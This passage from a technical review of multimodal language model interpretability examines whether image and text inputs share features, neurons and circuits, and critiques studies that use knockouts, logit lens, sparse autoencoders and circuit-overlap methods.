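| All other patches | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position reads the object mainly in the middle-to-late layers and takes some context from the rest of the picture in the early layers. Even when the object was hidden from the last position at every layer, two thirds of the performance remained, whereas replacing the same kind of patches had removed 86.67 per cent of correct answers to open questions. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other positions, probably the words of the question or the words "It is", which could still read the object.

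The drop to 0.89 for layers 21 to 31 is a problem for the timing argument. It suggests that LLaVA-1.5 still uses the image in these layers, and the logit lens works best in this model and these layers. However, the effect is small and based on about 100 questions, and some of it may come from layers 21 to 24, which also belong to the previous window.

#### Reading through the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced the indirect route in four LLaVA models. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They took about 5,500 questions from GQA that the models mostly answered correctly and measured how blocking changed the probability of the answer:

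$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability before blocking and $p_2$ the probability after. Blocking attention from the last position to the image hardly changed the probability. Blocking attention from the last position to the question in the middle layers lowered it by up to about 30 per cent for one type of question.

Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question words lowered the probability of the answer word more. The probability fell by about 60 per cent on average around layers 0 to 4, and by about 21 per cent around layer 10 for four of the six question types. When Zhang and colleagues divided the image by content, the early drop came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects relevant to the question, and the later one mostly from blocking the objects themselves. They infer that the question words receive information about the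 general scene first and then about the relevant details. The answer word becomes readable at the last position around the middle of the model, just after this transfer.

Each test blocked nine layers at once, so the drop at layer 10 could come from any of layers 6 to 14. Both drops still lie in the first 40 per cent of the model, well before the late layers where the logit lens works best.

In Neo's study the last position reads the object directly, while in Zhang's it hardly does, perhaps partly because the questions differ. Three of Zhang's six question types name the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", so the model can select a word already in the text. Neo's questions don't name the object. Zhang and colleagues found a slight direct flow for only one type, which asks an open question about an attribute, such as which part of the image the dog is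 in. The difference in questions can't be the whole explanation, because questions about what two objects have in common don't name the answer either, and they showed no such flow.

#### Which layers are enough for a description

A description needs more from the picture than a one-word answer does. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, blocked attention in InternVL2-76B as it described 80 COCO pictures. Unlike Rajaram's, their score depends on content. A language model lists the objects in the normal description and in the one written under blocking, and then compares the lists:

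$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of objects in both descriptions, $FN$ the number only in the normal one, and $FP$ the number only in the other. If the normal description mentions pigeons, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the other mentions only the pigeons and the bagel, the score is 0.8. In practice, that is also about the highest average to expect, because the judge doesn't always identify the same objects even when little has changed.

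| Attention to the image blocked | Score |
|---|---|
| For the words of the description, at all layers | 0.4 |
| For the words of the prompt, at all layers | 0 |
| From layer 40 onward | about 0.8 |
| Everywhere except layers 20 to 40 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence that a model can finish reading the visual tokens early. Kaduri and colleagues describe layers 20 to 40 as about a quarter of the model, so it has about 80 layers. When the model had access to the image only in those layers, its description was almost normal, and access in the second half added almost nothing.

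In the top row, the description could draw on the picture only through the words "describe the image". Those words had collected enough information for the model to identify a black cat in a sink, but it missed the toothpaste and the mouthwash. The model gets such details directly from the image patches. In the middle layers, attention from the word for an object peaked on or right beside that object almost 73 per cent of the time.

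The score of 0 for the prompt words is harder to interpret because the model's output was an apology for being unable to describe images, rather than a wrong description. The model may use the prompt positions to detect that there is a picture, and a refusal doesn't show what it could have read later.

These results also seem to conflict with the large early drop in Zhang's experiment, since InternVL2 still worked without the first 20 layers. But the models differ greatly in size, and the experiments use different measures. If the probability of the right answer falls by 60 per cent, from 0.95 to 0.38, that answer can still be more likely than any other word. Zhang's method would then record a large effect, while a score based on the final text would record none.

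### Recalling facts about what is in the picture

Questions that need outside knowledge also provide evidence about when the model reads the visual tokens. To say which country a glacier is in, for example, a model has to recognise the glacier and then recall a fact about it.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, located these steps in LLaVA-7B by causal tracing. They asked a question such as "Which city is this building located in?" about a photograph of the Space Needle. They then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which made the right answer unlikely, and copied vectors from the original run into the altered one, a few layers at a time. A layer's effect is the amount of probability it restores:

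$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{altered}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The largest effects came from the feed-forward steps in layers 1 to 4, compared with layers 4 to 7 in the text-only language model. Attention from "this building" to the image was strongest in the first layer and went mainly to the last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens. In layers 16 and 17, attention carried the result to the end of the question.

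Basu and colleagues suggested that the last visual tokens may summarise the picture. Neo and colleagues tested this by preventing the bottom row of patches from attending to the rest of the image, and performance didn't change at all. This doesn't rule out the idea entirely, because the image encoder could have put a summary in those tokens before the language model processed them. The last patches may also attract attention simply because they are closest to the text.

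The early effects could occur even if the model hasn't read the picture by layer 4. The photograph was in the prompt the whole time, and only the words had changed. Restoring the early vectors may just turn "Taj Mahal" back into "this building", so that the later layers can read the photograph as usual.

#### Recognition that comes too late

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, disturbed the image instead of the words and got a different result with LLaVA. They compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only counterparts, or with themselves where no counterpart exists, on 1,000 factual questions each. Each question had two versions, one that named a person, place or thing and one that showed a picture of it. They discarded pictures the model could not identify, so a wrong answer usually means the model failed to recall the fact. Eleven of the 14 models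 did worse with pictures than with names.

They studied five of the models more closely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" means that the model first wrote a few sentences about the subject and, when given a picture, also had to identify the subject.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, reasoning | Picture, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
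| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

To find the layers involved, they added noise to the name or to the visual tokens and estimated how much each attention or feed-forward step contributed to the change in the answer. For position $t$ and layer $\ell$ the estimate is

$$a_{\ell}(t) = \left|\, G_{\ell}(t) \cdot \left(H_{\ell}^{\text{clean}}(t) - H_{\ell}^{\text{noisy}}(t)\right) \right|$$

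where $H$ is the output of the step with and without noise, and the gradient $G$ measures how sensitive the final prediction is to that output. Given a name, every model relied on early layers at the positions of the name and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. Given a picture, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL showed the same two sites. The three LLaVA models showed only the one at the last position.

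Venhoff and colleagues explain this as a two-step problem, in which the model must recognise the subject of a picture and then recall facts about it. In their account, early feed-forward layers turn a name into facts about what it refers to, but LLaVA recognises the subject only after those layers, too late to use them for recall. Linear probes on the question words gave some support for this. The probes could hardly identify the object in LLaVA's early layers but improved sharply in its middle-to-late layers, whereas they did well at every layer of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

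The probes were trained on only ten images for each of 50 classes, so they could easily have missed information in LLaVA's early layers. This may be why the transfer appears later in the probe results than in Zhang's knockouts. The contrast with the other two models is more trustworthy, since the same small training set was enough for them.

The researchers also tested the explanation by intervening in the model. They took 100 questions that LLaVA got wrong from a picture and its text-only counterpart got right from a name. Copying the early feed-forward outputs for the name into LLaVA as it processed the picture corrected 35 per cent of the wrong answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16 per cent, and reusing LLaVA's own later visual tokens in earlier layers corrected 13 per cent.

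Part of the 35 per cent probably comes from how the researchers chose where to insert the vectors. They searched for the position that would push LLaVA most strongly towards the text-only model's answer, which was correct in all 100 cases, and reported the best range of layers. The random baseline did not benefit from this selection.

The results with reasoning are also weaker evidence than they seem. Writing the name out should help LLaVA because it turns the picture into text that the early layers can process. It cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's gap from 16 points to 8, but it didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen2.5-VL gained 15 points with pictures although it had hardly any gap to close, so reasoning evidently helps in other ways too.

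The missing early site is the important finding for a shared code because it suggests that LLaVA's early layers don't process a picture of a glacier the way they process the glacier's name. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to visual tokens being almost at right angles to word embeddings at the input, with an average cosine of only 0.06 to 0.08 (ignoring sign). That average is a poor measure of alignment, because it compares each patch with words in general, and most words have nothing to do with any given patch. It is also several times higher than the average of about 0.01 for unrelated random vectors of 5,120 numbers. The evidence that the early layers play no part comes from the patching experiments and doesn't depend on this comparison.

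### Where reading and text-likeness overlap

Layer numbers mean little across models of different sizes, so the table gives each result as a share of the model's depth.

| Evidence | Model | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens works best | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.7 of 33 | 78% |
| Logit lens works best | Qwen2-VL-2B | 25.1 of 29 | 87% |
| Visual tokens fit text autoencoders | Gemma-2-2B with CLIP | 18 of 26 | 69% |
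| Question reads the scene | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0–4 of 40 | 0–10% |
| Question reads the objects | LLaVA-1.5-13B | around 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Zeroing the image harms coherence | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | up to 12 of 32 | up to 38% |
| Access to the image is nearly enough | InternVL2-76B | 20–40 of about 80 | 25–50% |
| Last position reads the object most | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15–24 of 32 | 47–75% |
| Last position still reads the object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21–31 of 32 | 66–97% |

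Most of the reading happens in the first half of the model, and most of the resemblance to vocabulary words comes in the last third, so the timing argument is right to that extent. But the two overlap in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the only model with both kinds of measurement. Its last position reads objects most strongly just before the logit lens reaches its best layer, and somewhat less strongly at that layer. Reading ends earliest in InternVL2 by a measure of content, but none of these studies reports when that model's visual tokens look most like words.

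An attention step at layer 22 can read a purely visual direction just as well as the direction for "cat", so the overlap doesn't show that LLaVA-1.5 uses word-like visual tokens.

By LatentLens's measure, most visual tokens in small models already resembled text in the layers where the model reads them. The timing argument can show that the model doesn't mainly use the format of the unembedding matrix. But attention may still read the directions with which the middle layers represent words in context, because those directions are already present when the model reads the visual tokens.

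Results from newer models make the late peak look even less informative. *Too Late to Recall* found that the object in the picture could be decoded at Qwen2.5-VL's question positions from the first layers on, long before the layers where the logit lens works best in the related Qwen2-VL. Qwen2.5-VL was also one of the two models that used the same early layers to recall facts from pictures as from names, so early reading went together with more reuse of the text machinery. This contradicts the timing argument, which implies that Qwen2.5-VL should have little use for text-like representations of an image.

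*FlowMM* (2025) reports that text and image positions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B pay little attention to each other in the shallow layers. This appears to conflict with such early reading but may not, because attention weights don't measure how much information moves. Small weights on several hundred visual tokens can add up to a large change at a text position, especially if the vectors being copied are long. Settling this would require knockout experiments on Qwen2.5-VL like those Zhang and colleagues ran on LLaVA.

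## Whether the same features and circuits serve text and images

A language model applies the same weights at every position, whether it holds a word or an image patch. A picture of a horse and the word "horse" could therefore activate the same parts of the model even if their vectors are quite different overall. A shared code in the full sense requires something like this, because the same computation must read a concept from both text and images. Researchers have looked for these shared parts among single neurons, features that sparse autoencoders learn, and circuits, which are the sets of components a model needs for a particular task.

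### Neurons that write words at image positions

A feed-forward step contains thousands of units, or neurons. Each one responds to a single direction in the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector of its own:

$$f_i = \sum_k A_i^k\, w_k$$

$A_i^k$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $i$, and $w_k$ is the vector that the unit adds. Multiplying $w_k$ by the unembedding matrix shows which words the unit makes more likely, so the logit lens works on neurons as well as visual tokens.

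Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, applied this to the version of Merullo's model that joins GPT-J to BEIT, in which only the linear layer between them had learned from both text and images. The researchers took the first noun $c$ in the model's caption for a picture and gave each unit a score:

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

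Here $Z_k$ is the unit's value before its nonlinearity and $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun. A unit scores high if it is strongly active and the noun's score is sensitive to it. For each picture, they took the 100 highest-scoring units and kept those whose top ten words were mostly real English words, which left about half.

One of these units, in layer 14, responds to patches that show horses and promotes the words "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". The researchers also used CLIP to score how well the units' words fitted 1,000 COCO pictures. The words scored 23.43, the model's own captions scored 23.62, and the words scored 21.74 when the researchers shuffled which units went with which pictures. In 12 object categories, the patches that activated the units matched the object's outline better than the patches that activated random units from the same layers.

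The captions depend on these units. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring ones, about 1.4 per cent of GPT-J's feed-forward units, reduced the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units hardly changed it. The comparison favours the high-scoring units, though, because the researchers had selected them for their estimated effect on that noun. Units with high scores for a different noun would have been a stricter control.

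Most of the top units were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. The timing argument therefore doesn't fit this model well, because word directions enter the residual stream at image positions early enough for text positions to read them. (Decoding the output of an early layer with the unembedding matrix has its usual weakness, but that should make fitting words harder to find.)

It is less clear whether these neurons respond to a picture of a horse as they do to the word "horse". GPT-J was trained only on text, so its neurons must have acquired their functions from text, but the main experiments measured only their responses to pictures. In text, a neuron that promotes "horse" is most useful just before the word, for example after "the jockey fell off his". An image patch showing a horse may therefore resemble a context in which "horse" comes next. The picture would then promote the word through the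 same neurons as certain sentences do, without having the same direction as the word itself.

Schwettmann and colleagues also looked up the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each vector from the linear layer. These tokens matched the picture no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors (19.22 against 19.17 on the CLIP rating), so the researchers concluded that translation between the modalities happens inside the language model. The LatentLens results are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, because comparing the vectors with isolated tokens would miss any resemblance to words in context.

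### Features learned from text that respond to pictures

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. The largest had about 34 million features. The autoencoders' training data was all text, yet many of the features also responded to pictures of the things they represent. One feature responds to both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper reports similar features for cities, people and chemical elements, which respond to images and to names in many languages.

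The autoencoders weren't trained on images, yet Sonnet's image vectors evidently have large enough components along these features' directions to activate them. This is better evidence for shared directions than features from an autoencoder trained on both text and images, because training on both could combine a text direction and a separate image direction into one feature.

The Sonnet result also contrasts with Kravets and colleagues' results for LLaMA, in which features learned from text rarely matched the picture. They had frozen their language model, so it had not learned from images, whereas Sonnet's language layers probably had, since Sonnet was a finished commercial product that accepted images.

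The evidence from Sonnet is also limited. Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they were easy to interpret, and say that the examples don't represent all features. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's vectors, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. Even if a picture of the bridge activates the bridge feature, most of what the model uses to recognise the bridge could lie in the unexplained part. The researchers showed that changing a feature's strength changes what Sonnet writes, so the model uses these features in some way. Showing that Sonnet uses the bridge feature to recognise a photograph would require removing the feature from the photograph's positions and checking whether Sonnet still names the bridge.

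### Features learned from text and images together

Rajaram and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA-NeXT but trained each autoencoder on a mix of vectors from text and image positions. They used 1.2 million captioned images and trained one autoencoder at each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24.

Expert raters then judged whether the features were multimodal. For each feature, a rater looked at examples from each tenth of its activation range, with text and images shown separately. The rater described what the feature responded to in text and what it responded to in images, or marked it as uninterpretable. The feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The raters judged neurons the same way.

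The shares of multimodal features and multimodal neurons both rose from layer to layer. Neurons were almost as interpretable as autoencoder features, but far more of them responded only to text. The researchers published the shares only as a chart. They describe the sample as 25 features and 50 neurons from the five layers, "for a total of 250 features", but 25 features and 50 neurons from each layer would total 375. With 25 features per layer, half of them multimodal, the standard error of each layer's share would be 10 percentage points, so only a large rise between layers would be convincing.

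The text side of the judgement has a weakness too. If the model processed each caption after its picture, a feature that fires on the word "boots" may be responding to information copied from the picture into the caption's token positions. Showing the raters text that had no accompanying picture would rule this out.

The share at layers 8 and 12 also matters more than whether the share rises, because only the autoencoders at those two layers are at depths where zeroing the visual tokens still damaged LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions.

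#### Features that change the description

Rajaram and colleagues showed that features of this kind can affect what the model writes. When they activated a feature related to water at every image position, the model described a cannon on dry land as having a moat filled with water. They also approximated their image-derived steering vectors as sums of features. Twenty features steered about as well as the original vector, and judging by the images that activated them, these features matched the target and source classes.

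The researchers didn't report how many of the twenty also responded to matching text. If most did, the failure of vectors computed from class names might be due to the method used to compute them. If most responded only to images, LLaVA-NeXT would seem to recognise ImageNet classes through directions that text doesn't use.

The features don't explain everything the model responds to. Replacing the visual tokens with their reconstructions reduced accuracy only slightly on three image question-answering tests, so the autoencoders preserved most of the information the model needed for them. But when the researchers altered a picture's pixels to make the model name a different class, hundreds of features with no obvious connection to either class changed, so the answer could change without the corresponding features switching on or off.

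#### One feature with different effects

Even a feature that genuinely responds to both modalities may do different things in each. Suppose a feature has direction $d$ and activation $z$ at position $i$. For a small change, removing it alters the score $y$ of an answer word by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx -z\,\left(d \cdot \nabla_{h_i} y\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_i} y$ measures how sensitive the answer is to each coordinate of the vector at that position. It depends on what information later layers use from that position, which can differ between a word and an image patch.

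In case C of the earlier example, the text cat is (1, 0, 0) and the image cat is (1, 1, 5). A feature with the direction (1, 0, 0) activates at 1 on both, so a rater would call it multimodal. If the gradient for the answer "cat" is (1, 0, 0) at the text position and (0, 1, 0) at the image position, removing the feature lowers the score by 1 for text but doesn't change it for the image. The feature is therefore active on both inputs but affects the answer only for text.

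### How far features overlap

Two studies from 2025 measured overlap between features for text and features for images without asking people to describe them.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 while the model captioned ImageNet pictures. They then asked the model to define a concept without a picture ("What is a clock?") and, separately, to describe a picture of a clock. For nearly every class they examined, many of the most active 1 per cent of features were the same in both cases.

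But Olson and colleagues took the features for the picture from the model's response, not from its visual tokens. A definition of a clock and a description of a pictured clock use many of the same words, so the model should have similar features at those positions even if it represents clocks in images completely differently. The researchers call the finding qualitative and preliminary. It shows at most that the representations of text and images have converged by the time the model writes its response.

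Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, compared 21 separate encoders. They trained autoencoders on each one and looked at how the features responded to the same collection of pictures and captions. For every feature in encoder $A$ they found the feature in encoder $B$ that correlated with it best, then averaged the correlations with more weight on the more active features:

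$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \text{corr}\left(f_i^A, f_j^B\right), \qquad \text{score}_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

$S_i$ is the total activation of feature $i$ over the collection. If a feature in an image encoder fires for photographs of trains and a feature in a text encoder fires for the captions of those photographs, the two features are highly correlated. The table shows averages for ten large encoders on COCO.

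| Layers compared | Image to image | Text to text | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.463 | 0.367 | 0.204 | 0.168 |
| Last only | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.213 | 0.173 |

Cornet and colleagues conclude that text and image encoders share features mostly in their last layers. Their figures support a weaker claim, since features from all layers matched across modalities about as well as features from the last layers did, though the features from all layers had more candidates to match with. Encoders of the same modality, by contrast, clearly have much less in common in the last layers.

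Training on picture-caption pairs didn't guarantee more overlap. SigLIP2's image and text encoders were trained together, but their overlap scores were only 0.171 and 0.050, depending on the direction. DINOv2 and BERT, which were trained separately, scored 0.233 and 0.177. Language does seem to influence some visual features, however. One of CLIP's features responds to horses, skis, bikes and jet skis, which look nothing alike but are all things people ride. Encoders trained with captions tended to have a similar feature, while purely visual encoders did not.

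These correlations, like the neighbour counts behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, can show only that representations have similar geometry. But LLaVA gets its visual tokens from CLIP, and a feature like the one for riding means that some of this visual input is already organised the way language is before the language model processes it.

### The same task in text and in pictures

To compare computations directly, one needs a model that does the same task in both modalities. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, wrote five pairs of tasks for Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B:

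- Counting: how many trees are there in a list of seven words, or in a picture of the same kind of collection?
- Arithmetic: what is the result of a calculation, given as text or printed on a white image?
- Ordering: what colour is, say, the third object from the left in a described or pictured scene of four objects?
- Factual recall: what sport does an athlete play, which country is a landmark in, or what instrument does a musician play, given a name or a photograph?
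- Sentiment: is a described or pictured scene happy, sad or neutral?

The researchers removed photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a basketball. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for text and then for images.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
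| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Text was easier in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the researchers wanted to know why.

#### Finding the circuits

In this study, a component is one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at one position. To estimate how much a component matters, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with another that has a different answer. They then estimated what would happen if the component behaved as it does on the other prompt:

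$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

$a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the two prompts. LD is the score of the right answer minus the score of the other prompt's answer, and the sum averages the gradient of LD over $k = 5$ inputs between the two prompts. This approximation lets researchers rate every component at once instead of testing each one separately.

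The circuit is the smallest set of top-rated components that can nearly do the task alone. To check this, the researchers gave all the other components their activations from the other prompt and computed the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the full model scores the right answer 4 points above the other answer, an LD of 4, and replacing every component lowers the LD to −4. A circuit with an LD of 2.4 then has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.8, which was the threshold. On average, the circuits contained 7 per cent of the components for text and 15 per cent for images.

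#### Little overlap

The researchers divided each circuit into data positions, which hold the picture or its textual equivalent, question positions, and the answer position, which is the last token of the prompt. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, then corrected it for chance using random circuits of the same size. For example, if random circuits overlap by 0.09, a raw overlap of 0.20 becomes $(0.20 - 0.09)/(1 - 0.09)$, or about 0.12.

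| Positions | Overlap after correction | After exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Still works well |
| Answer | 38% | Still works well |

The full circuits for text and images shared only 18 per cent of their components. Gemma-3 showed the same pattern as the other models, although its language model was trained on images from the start of pre-training.

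The low overlap at the question positions is surprising, because the words there are nearly the same in both versions. This may be partly because the method chooses between interchangeable components. Two text circuits found from different halves of the text prompts might also overlap imperfectly, so their overlap would be a fairer upper limit than a perfect score.

#### Exchanging parts of the circuits

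The third column of the table suggests that this does happen. Nikankin and colleagues took a text circuit and replaced its question components with those from the image circuit:

$$c^{D}_{\text{text}} \cup c^{Q}_{\text{text}} \cup c^{A}_{\text{text}} \;\longrightarrow\; c^{D}_{\text{text}} \cup c^{Q}_{\text{image}} \cup c^{A}_{\text{text}}$$

Each circuit has components at the data, question and answer positions. The researchers replaced the text circuit's question components with the image circuit's and ran the resulting circuit on ordinary text prompts. They exchanged the lists of components to keep active, not the activations. The new circuit did the text task almost as well as the original, and the reverse exchange worked on images. Exchanging the answer components gave similar results.

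The question components include the attention heads that fetch information from the data positions. Some of the heads that fetch it from a picture can therefore also fetch it from words, as a shared code would require. But an attention head reads many directions at once, so it could read "banana" along one direction in text and another in an image. The exchange shows that the modalities can use the same components, but it doesn't show whether those components read the same code in both.

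Swapping the data components reduced performance to the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the model processes the content of images and text in completely different ways, and that this is the main reason for the gap in accuracy.

A model can process text and images differently and still represent them in the same code. When the prompt contains the word "banana", the model gets the identity of the fruit from a single token. When it contains a picture, components at the image positions may have to combine evidence from many patches before they can represent a banana. These two tasks probably need different components, even if both end by writing the same direction. If one neuron responds to banana patches, another responds to the word, and both add (1, 0, 0) to the residual stream, the model has a shared code for bananas even though the circuits don't overlap.

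Exchanging activations between text and images would test directly whether they share a code, and the paired prompts suit this test well. In the ordering task, one could subtract the activation for "yellow" from the activation for "cyan" in the text prompts, add the difference to the activations at the patches of a yellow object, and see whether the model calls the object cyan.

#### Feeding late visual tokens back

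Nikankin and colleagues next asked whether visual tokens become text-like too late. For each visual token $v_i$ at layer $l$, they found the most similar vector $t_j$ among the data tokens of the matching text prompt, then averaged over the $N$ visual tokens:

$$\text{alignment}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, \cos\left(v_i^l, t_j^l\right)$$

Alignment rose with depth and usually became high only after information from the image had reached the question positions. Gemma-3 was an exception, with high alignment through most of the model. Like other measures that compare the modalities at the same layer, this one can rise because the text vectors change.

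The model might do better if it had the later visual tokens sooner. To test this, the researchers ran each picture through the model once, recorded the visual tokens from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This method, which they call back-patching, raised accuracy on the five image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap between images and text. The table shows the gains in percentage points on three of the tasks and on 3,000 questions from VQAv2.

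| Model | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4.0 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Pixtral's gain on sentiment is by far the largest, and without it the average gain over the five tasks would be about 3.7 points. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers for each task and reported the best, which inflates small gains. On sentiment, a difference of 2.1 points is about five of the 245 pictures. The VQAv2 gains are harder to dismiss because the sample was much larger. Repeating the procedure several times lowered accuracy in all but one case. The researchers attribute this drop to the vectors becoming increasingly unlike anything the model normally processes.

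The paper attributes the improvement to the visual tokens being more text-like. But visual tokens from later layers have also had more processing, which might help on its own. To separate the two effects, the paper also back-patches text prompts, where any benefit must come from the extra processing. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79 per cent of cases.

This control is biased towards their explanation because most of the text tasks left less room for improvement. Qwen2-VL got 99.2 per cent of the arithmetic questions right as text and 67.6 per cent as images, so back-patching could add at most 0.8 points for text and 32.4 for images. The layers that worked best also fit the explanation poorly. For both arithmetic and factual recall, Qwen2-VL did best with visual tokens from layer 11 of 28, well before the late layers where alignment is highest.

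A better control would keep the extra processing but remove the resemblance to text, for example by deleting the text directions from the late visual tokens before inserting them. If accuracy still rose, the resemblance would not be the cause.

### Whether the modalities meet only at the text positions

These results suggest that text and images are represented separately at first, and gain a shared representation only when information from the visual tokens reaches the question or the answer. This is consistent with the exchange of circuit parts, which works at the question and answer positions but fails at the data positions. It is also consistent with Luo and colleagues' task vectors, which clustered by task at a text position while the examples themselves remained divided by modality, and with the overlap that Olson and colleagues found while LLaVA was generating text.

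The word "only" is the weak part of this view. The neurons in GPT-J promote words that fit the image at image positions in the first 40 per cent of the model, and removing them changes the caption. Inserting text directions at image positions also changed PaliGemma2's and Chameleon's answers about colour, so later layers can use at least some word directions there. However, Nikankin and colleagues studied three other models, and a jointly trained model such as Chameleon may differ from one with an adapter.

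Gemma-3 appears in both groups of evidence. *Too Late to Recall* found that it relied on early layers to recall facts whether it was given a name or a picture, which suggested that it reused the text machinery for images. Nikankin and colleagues found almost no common components at the model's data positions, even for factual recall. Both findings can be true because the first compares whole layers and the second compares individual heads and neurons. An early layer has thousands of neurons, and Gemma-3 may use some of them for a landmark's name and others for its photograph. It is not known whether the two sets of neurons write the same directions. Comparing the feed-forward outputs for paired names and photographs would show this, and would require no new model or training.
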